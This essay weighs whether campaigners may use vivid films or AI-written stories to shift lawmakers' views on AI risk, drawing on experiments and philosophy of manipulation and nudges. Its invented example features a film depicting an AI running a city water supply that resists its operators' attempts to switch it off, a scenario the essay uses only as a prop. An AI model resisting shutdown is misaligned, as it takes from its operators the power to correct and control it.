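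Writing down reasons worked at least as well as doing calculations, which is a little surprising. Perhaps people who must explain a choice notice that they have ignored the numbers. Chen and Libgober warn against applying their results directly to policymakers, and think people probably remained too inattentive to scale even with the procedures. Still, the idea would be easy to try. Congress, unlike the agencies, has no duty to give reasons for its laws, but a committee chair could ask members to write two sentences on why a danger deserves the money proposed for it.

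Plain information can change what officials do as well as what they say. *How Research Affects Policy* describes an experiment in which researchers told Brazilian mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. The mayors' towns became 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. This weakens the assumption that officials will ignore evidence unless someone stirs their emotions first, although the experiment wasn't about scale.

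### Making distant risks feel close

Two 2026 papers describe attempts to use AI to make distant dangers feel personal. The first, *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues), presents a system that helps people write a story about their own lives after some event. A participant gives details about her circumstances, and the system writes an opening and then suggests phrases as she continues. In one study, a group wrote for about six minutes about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to research training. In another, participants wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day. Other participants read an expert's story on the same topic or used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

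The table shows how far the personal stories moved people, in standard deviations.

| Topic and comparison | How close the risk felt | Support for policy |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding, against the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding, against irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (may be chance) |
| Satellites, against the expert's story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellites, against irrelevant writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

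The stories made both risks feel closer by about the same amount, but only the satellite stories substantially changed what people supported. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people already had settled opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. Participants who knew little about science funding shifted their views somewhat, while the rest hardly changed theirs. If this is right, this method would work best on officials who have never thought about a danger, and many members of Congress are in that position with AI.

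Some participants complained that the satellite scenario was "a bit too doomsday to be believable." Others became absorbed in their own predicament and lost sight of the policy, and one participant's story included a call to an aunt who had died. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that someone could use the system to make an invented risk feel as close as a real one. They measured attitudes immediately afterwards, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted.

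AI-written letters had less success. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, gave American parents one of three accounts of life in 2050 with and without strong action on climate change: a factual report, an AI-written letter from an unnamed person in the future, or an AI-written letter presented as coming from their own child. Both letters increased parents' empathy for people living in 2050, but neither detectably changed their support for climate policy or whether they gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The child's letter did no better than the stranger's.

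The letters also made the good future seem less likely. Compared with parents who read the report, those who read the stranger's letter rated it 0.42 points less likely on a seven-point scale, and those who read their child's letter rated it 0.30 points less likely. Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so the result is tentative. Fear appeals that offer no remedy have a similar problem.

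The failure is limited evidence for several reasons. The researchers planned groups of equal size but analysed only the parents who had opened both versions of the future. That left 659 readers of the report and about 500 of each letter, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. The letters also didn't score higher than the report on the study's measure of vividness, which asked how realistic they seemed. Parents may also have learned to discount messages that claim to come from the year 2050.

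### Noticing a risk and judging its size

These experiments support the modest claim that vividness can get a neglected risk noticed. In both of Ashkinaze and colleagues' studies, the stories had the most effect at the bottom of the scale, where they reduced the number of people who felt that the issue had almost nothing to do with them. Hsee and Rottenstreich's theory predicts something similar, since feeling responds to the difference between nothing and something. A short demonstration can make a congressman who has never heard of unguarded models start giving them some weight.

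There is no comparable evidence that vividness helps officials judge how much weight to give the risk. None of the three 2026 experiments varied the number of people at risk, so a participant who felt closer to a satellite attack might have felt just as close to one that affected a single town. A direct test would give officials either a plain or a vivid account of a danger to 100, 10,000 or a million people, then check whether the vivid version made their valuations rise more steeply with the number of people. The panda experiment comes closest to this test, and its vivid version made valuations rise less steeply with the number of pandas.

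## Whether correcting a bias justifies an emotional appeal

Even if the doubts about vividness and scale are mistaken, and a frightening film would bring an official's judgement closer to the truth, showing it to her might still be wrong. Most people would object to a pharmacist slipping medicine into a customer's tea, even if it was the right medicine and made the customer healthier.

A defence of the film needs five premises:

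1. The official undervalues the risk because of a bias.
2. The film moves her judgement the right way.
3. The speaker has good grounds for knowing which way is right.
4. No less intrusive method would do.
5. Improving her judgement like this does not wrong her.

In an invented case, a campaigner has a ten-minute film in which an AI system that runs a city's water supply resists its operators' attempts to switch it off. Two committee members, Carver and Tilley, will watch it together. In this example, the evidence supports a one in 100 chance of such a disaster within ten years. Carver thinks the chance is about one in 10,000, and Tilley thinks it is one in five.

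### When low concern is a bias

The best-known proposal for using vividness against a bias comes from Christine Jolls and Cass Sunstein's *Debiasing through Law* (2006). Many people know roughly how dangerous a product is but expect to be lucky themselves. Jolls and Sunstein suggested that the law could require sellers to give a truthful account of one person's injury instead of a general warning. People tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily think of an example, and this second error would partly offset their optimism. They would still be free to buy the product.

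This reasoning is harder to apply to AI because there is no record of AI disasters we can use to check whether a story has pushed people's estimates too far. Confidence in one's own luck also can't explain why Carver thinks the disaster is unlikely to happen to anyone.

Her low estimate does not prove that she is biased, either. She may have read the evidence and trusted it less than the campaigner does, or she may remember failed predictions of technological disaster. To call her biased, he needs some sign of error other than her disagreement with him. He could ask her about a risk of one in 1,000 every year, and later about a risk of one in 100 over ten years. These are almost the same risk, so if she calls the first negligible and the second serious, something other than the evidence is affecting her answers. He would have to ask her herself, because Toma and Bell found that officials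 differ widely in how much they neglect scale.

### One film, two officials

Suppose the film multiplies each viewer's odds of disaster by ten. Carver's odds rise from 1:9,999 to 10:9,999, a probability of about one in 1,000. Tilley's rise from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of about 71 per cent. The committee is considering two bills. One would make utilities report AI failures, and is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above one in 2,000. The other would ban AI from all public utilities, and is worthwhile only if the chance is above one in two.

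| | Carver | Tilley | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the film | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 100 |
| Estimate after the film | about 1 in 1,000 | about 7 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Vote on the reporting rule | changes from no to yes | yes both times | yes |
| Vote on the ban | no both times | changes from no to yes | no |

The film wins two votes, but the evidence supports only one of them. The campaigner would have concluded that the film improves officials' judgement if he had shown it only to Carver.

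In *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, Rebecca Brown accepts that an emotive message can sometimes make people's beliefs more accurate by impressing on them reasons they already have. But she points out that it is hard to tailor such a message so that its recipients generally respond with the appropriate emotion. This difficulty applies to addressing a committee whose members start with very different views as well as to writing an anti-smoking leaflet.

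The third premise, that the speaker knows which way is right, is easier to defend for some officials than for others. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) argues that manipulators replace the choices of people whose lives are at stake with those of outsiders, who probably lack critical information. This objection is strong when the target is a patient, but weaker for Carver, who is not deciding about her own life and probably knows less about AI than the campaigner does. But she may know more about what water companies can afford, whether there are enough inspectors, and what else the money could buy, so the campaigner could be right about the danger and still be wrong about how she should vote.

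The campaigner doesn't need an exact figure to know that Carver is too calm and Tilley too worried, if both members' estimates fall outside the range of serious ones. But if a third member puts the chance at one in 50, inside that range, he has no good grounds for thinking that she needs to be more afraid, even if his own estimate is one in ten.

### Gentler methods

Jolls and Sunstein could say that a vivid story is less intrusive than the obvious alternative of banning the product. But a campaigner in a briefing has less intrusive options than a vivid story, including the side-by-side comparisons and calculators that made officials more sensitive to scale in Toma and Bell's study. He could also tell the members that the evidence supports a chance of about one in 100, and explain why. That would give Carver a reason to raise her estimate and Tilley a reason to lower his, whereas the film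 pushes both estimates up.

Plain figures may fail. An official may not read the briefing note, and in a real emergency there may be no time to try again. The fourth premise is plausible in those cases. Even then, the campaigner could use a short clip to get Carver's attention and use the figures to show her how worried she should be. That would be less intrusive than relying on the film for both.

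### Nudges that help people respond to reasons

The best support for the fifth premise comes from the debate over nudges. A nudge, such as putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria, presents a choice in a way that makes one option more likely without removing the others. Critics say that nudges bypass people's reasoning. In *Nudges in a post-truth world* (2017), the philosopher Neil Levy replies that some of them, which he calls nudges to reason, make people more responsive to genuine evidence.

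Levy cites a study in which corrections of myths about Barack Obama's health reforms worked on both liberals and conservatives when they came from Republicans. Someone who speaks against his own side's interests has less reason to lie, so it makes sense to trust him more. Levy concludes that choosing such a speaker appeals to people's reasoning. By the same logic, the campaigner could fairly ask Carver to meet an engineer who sells AI to water companies and would lose business under the reporting rule.

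Levy also regards emotion as part of good reasoning, since people would face an impossible number of options if feelings did not steer them towards a few. This seems to help the case for the film. But he makes an exception for mechanisms that mostly give false alarms. Where missing a real danger did our ancestors much more harm than a needless scare, evolution could favour a mechanism that goes off too often, and fear is plausibly an example. Such a mechanism does not reliably track the truth, so his defence doesn't cover a nudge that relies on it, even if the nudge happens to improve someone's judgement.

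He is more generous in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, where he argues that well-designed nudges are themselves reasons, presented to mechanisms suited to respond to reasons. When people overrate terrorism and underrate heart disease, he blames the information that reaches them, not an unreasoning part of the mind. On this view, the film could give Carver a good reason to worry more, but it would give Tilley a bad one, because it draws more attention to a danger he already overrates.

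Geoff Keeling objected that nudges to reason may still fail to respect autonomy. In *Nudges to reason*, Levy (2017) replies that people can use these nudges to deceive, but they can also use arguments to deceive. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks nudges are especially suspect, but it doesn't show that a particular film is legitimate.

Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, agrees that people can reason well while being nudged, but warns that the designer of a nudge can rely on this good reasoning to bring them round to the designer's ends. Massimo Renzo makes a similar complaint about well-meant manipulation. If I manipulate you into achieving a goal you already have, I still impose on you my own aim that you achieve it. Carver could make the same objection even if she later decided that the reporting rule was excellent.

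Sarah Buss is less troubled by manipulation. She argues that its target usually still makes her own choice, and that an autonomous person would not necessarily reject it. Her main example is romantic love, which people value even though it often involves a good deal of manipulation. But people who fall in love generally have some idea of what they are getting into, whereas Carver expected a briefing.

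How Carver reached the right answer also matters for a practical reason. Grundmann, in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, describes how someone could use automatic mental mechanisms, sometimes even biases, to push people towards true beliefs when evidence doesn't move them. But a belief that Carver holds only because of a film may not last. If a technology company shows her a soothing film a month later, she will have no argument against it.

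### Whether unavoidable framing excuses deliberate framing

Some defenders of nudges argue that nobody can present a choice neutrally. A doctor must describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, and if she gives both, one has to come first. Likewise, the campaigner must say either that there is one chance in 100 of disaster or 99 chances in 100 of avoiding it. If he can't help influencing Carver, he might as well influence her towards the truth.

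The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into other passengers. He takes advantage of this to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but this does not excuse him for deliberately pushing his rival off the train.

The story shows that an influence can be unavoidable in general and still wrong when someone uses it on purpose. It does not show that deliberate framing is always wrong. Few people would have minded if Jones had used the crush to steer a stranger away from the closing door. The campaigner presumably thinks he is helping Carver in the same way, but he is only entitled to think so if he has good grounds for believing that Carver is in danger of making a mistake and that his appeal will help.

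The argument also falls far short of justifying a film, because he has to choose and order his words but doesn't have to hire actors or a composer.

### Manipulating officials whom industry has manipulated

Carver may already have heard from lobbyists who played down the danger. *Can Manipulative Health Campaigns Be Justified?*, by the philosopher T. M. Wilkinson, considers whether this kind of earlier influence makes a difference. Wilkinson describes a Californian advertisement in which a glamorous man lights a cigarette as a beautiful woman approaches. The cigarette wilts, and she walks away. The voiceover says that researchers believe cigarettes are a leading cause of impotence. Wilkinson thinks someone could fairly call this manipulative, since it plays on male fears and blurs the difference between smoking being a leading cause of impotence and impotence being a likely result of smoking.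 But tobacco companies had spent years portraying smoking as manly and sexy.

He identifies two ways in which such counter-manipulation might leave people's autonomy undamaged, where autonomy mainly means freedom from other people's control. The advertisement might free smokers from the tobacco companies' influence by jolting them into seeing another side or by making them wary of everyone, which he calls de-manipulation. Alternatively, it might replace one manipulation with another. Smokers would then be no more independent than before, but they would be healthier, which would decide the matter in the advertisement's favor.

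Wilkinson attaches several conditions to the second defence:

- Freeing people from manipulation altogether must not be possible.
- The campaign must use methods no worse than its opponents'. If they used a wordless cowboy, it may not reply with an outright lie.
- Its result must be better all things considered, because health is not always the most important value.
- It must not stop people from recovering their independence by themselves later on, though he doubts that anyone knows how to predict this.

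Even then, he has some sympathy for the view that one wrong doesn't justify another, and he warns that health agencies could lose the public's trust.

Lobbyists had reassured congressional staff about guardrails. If they misled the staff, CivAI's biological demonstration could count as de-manipulation, because it restored the staff's ability to judge the lobbyists' claim for themselves. But the demonstration did this by presenting a relevant counterexample, which need not be manipulative.

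De-manipulation that goes too far also harms a lawmaker more than a smoker. A smoker who decides that every advertisement is a lie can throw away his cigarettes and lose nothing. Carver depends on outsiders for most of what she knows about AI, so if she comes to distrust them all, she will have very little information to work with.

Substitution is harder to justify because it requires industry to have manipulated the official, not just lobbied her. Wilkinson contrasts the smoking advertisement with one that uses maternal guilt to promote breast screening, where as far as he knows there is no successful manipulation to counter. An official who has heard nothing about AI is in a similar position. The tie-breaker is also less secure, because people disagree about whether a given AI law would do more good than harm, while hardly anyone doubts that quitting smoking is healthier.

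Most importantly, his defence does not cover biases. If Carver neglects the size of a disaster because large numbers don't move her, nobody is controlling her. A manipulative film would then reduce her independence rather than leave it unchanged. The campaigner could still argue that a better decision justifies the loss, but he couldn't claim to be restoring independence that a lobbyist had taken away.

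### Whether the stakes excuse manipulation

The campaigner might admit that his film manipulates Carver but say that preventing human extinction matters more. The strength of this excuse depends on what kind of wrong it is to manipulate someone, and philosophers have discussed several answers.

If no consequences can justify manipulation, an advocate may not manipulate an official even to save everyone alive. Kant notoriously held this view about lying, but few philosophers hold it about manipulation, partly because it would also condemn an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist to find a hidden bomb.

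If manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, preventing extinction could outweigh that wrong. But the wrong would still count, so the campaigner would have a moral reason to try an honest method first and would arguably owe Carver an explanation afterwards.

A third possibility is that manipulation is only presumptively wrong, or what philosophers call *prima facie* wrong. In some circumstances, such as misdirection in sport, the presumption disappears and manipulation isn't wrong at all. If a threat of extinction had the same effect, the campaigner would have no moral reason to prefer an honest briefing to a manipulative one, even if both would work equally well. This is hard to accept, since Carver, unlike an athlete, has not agreed to play a game in which misdirection is allowed.

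Marcia Baron combines the last two views. She holds that the presumption sometimes disappears, and that where it remains, other considerations can still outweigh the wrong. Her position fits both the football pitch and the bomb examples, and it seems the most plausible of these positions. Cohen rejects even a presumption, but his harmless everyday examples don't help us decide whether to frighten a legislator, so he would have to judge the film on its details.

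The bomb is also a much easier case than the film. The interrogator knows there is a bomb, the prisoner hid it, and the police can soon check whether he told the truth. Carver has done nothing wrong, and nobody can check whether her vote prevented a catastrophe.

### Counting the speaker's own error

Someone who claims high enough stakes can excuse almost anything by counting the lives it might save. About eight billion people are alive, so lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. Compared with that, misleading one official looks trivial, but so does bribing her or forging a video.

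The sum assumes that the campaigner is right. A law that Congress passes in fright might hand the lead to less careful developers, and officials who discover a trick might ignore the next warning. Suppose the film has a probability *q* of lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million, and otherwise raises it by the same amount. The expected gain is then

(2*q* − 1) × 8,000 lives.

The expected gain is 8,000 lives if he is certain to be right, 1,600 if *q* is 60 per cent, and zero if *q* is 50 per cent. If *q* is 40 per cent, there is an expected loss of 1,600 lives. Higher stakes increase both the possible gain and the possible loss, so they don't determine whether he should show the film.

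At 60 per cent, the film still looks better than doing nothing, but he could also give an honest briefing. Suppose the briefing would have half as much effect but an 80 per cent chance of helping, because Carver could spot some of his mistakes. Its expected gain would be (0.8 − 0.2) × 4,000, or 2,400 lives, which is more than the film's. These figures are invented, and different figures would favour the film. The example shows why a speaker who might be wrong has a reason to leave the official's judgement intact, however high the stakes are.

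Other people also claim enormous stakes. Someone who thinks AI will soon cure most diseases, or that a hostile country will use it to win a war, could use the same calculation to justify a film against regulation. If they all act on it, Carver will receive manipulative films that contradict each other.

### Three tests

Three simple tests might help a campaigner decide whether an appeal is legitimate. None of them is reliable alone.

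One test is publicity, or whether the appeal would still work if the speaker explained its method. He might tell the committee that the film's events are invented and that he chose the music to make people anxious. This test works well against trickery. A clip of the one useful answer in 50 loses most of its force once the presenter mentions the other 49. The test is not impossibly strict, either, since *Nudgeability*, a review of research on when nudges work, finds that their effects don't depend on people being unaware of them.

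That finding also shows why passing the test proves little. If an influence works even on people who know about it, openness doesn't guarantee that they are responding to reasons. Guilt trips and nagging work even when people recognise them, and the film may frighten Tilley just as much after the campaigner has explained the music. The test can also be too strict. Someone who plays an official a fake message in her own voice may need to surprise her for a moment to show how convincing it is. This seems acceptable if she has agreed to a demonstration and he explains the trick immediately afterwards.

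Another test is whether the official would endorse the appeal on reflection. Aylsworth's *Autonomy and Manipulation* defends a similar standard for advertising, under which an advertiser may manipulate people's desires if those people accept this or would accept it. Levy doubts that such tests are reliable, because people often have false ideas about how they reason and disown influences that help them.

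The endorsement test could give badly wrong answers for both Carver and Tilley. Carver prides herself on ignoring emotion, so she might reject the film even though it improved her estimate. Tilley might welcome it because it confirms his fears. A better test would be whether they would endorse the film if they were well informed. Brown reports a similar proposal by Andrew Oxman and colleagues that well-informed people should agree with the justification for persuading. If Tilley knew that the evidence supported a 1 in 100 chance, he would probably resent a film that raised his estimate to 7 in 10. But people who disagree about the evidence will also disagree about who is well informed.

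The last test is symmetry, or whether the speaker would accept the same method from opponents. It is a good way for speakers to notice what they have left out. Suppose an industry group made a film about a girl who dies of a disease that AI would have cured if a licensing law had not delayed the research. The campaigner would want to know how likely the cure was and whether the law would have delayed it. He should therefore answer the same questions about his water supply example.

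But the result depends on how they describe the method. A health official who uses pictures of diseased lungs might object to the tobacco companies' cowboy. That is inconsistent if the method is "using emotive pictures", but not if it is "using emotive pictures that match the evidence". A campaigner and a lobbyist who both think any method is acceptable in politics would pass, because each would accept the other's worst methods, but that wouldn't help the officials they misled.

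The film shown to Tilley can pass all three tests in their simple form. It still frightens him after an explanation, he is glad to have seen it, and the campaigner might tolerate a similar film from the other side. But it leaves him further from the truth and persuades him to vote for a ban that the evidence doesn't support. The campaigner could have foreseen this by asking both members for their estimates before showing the film.
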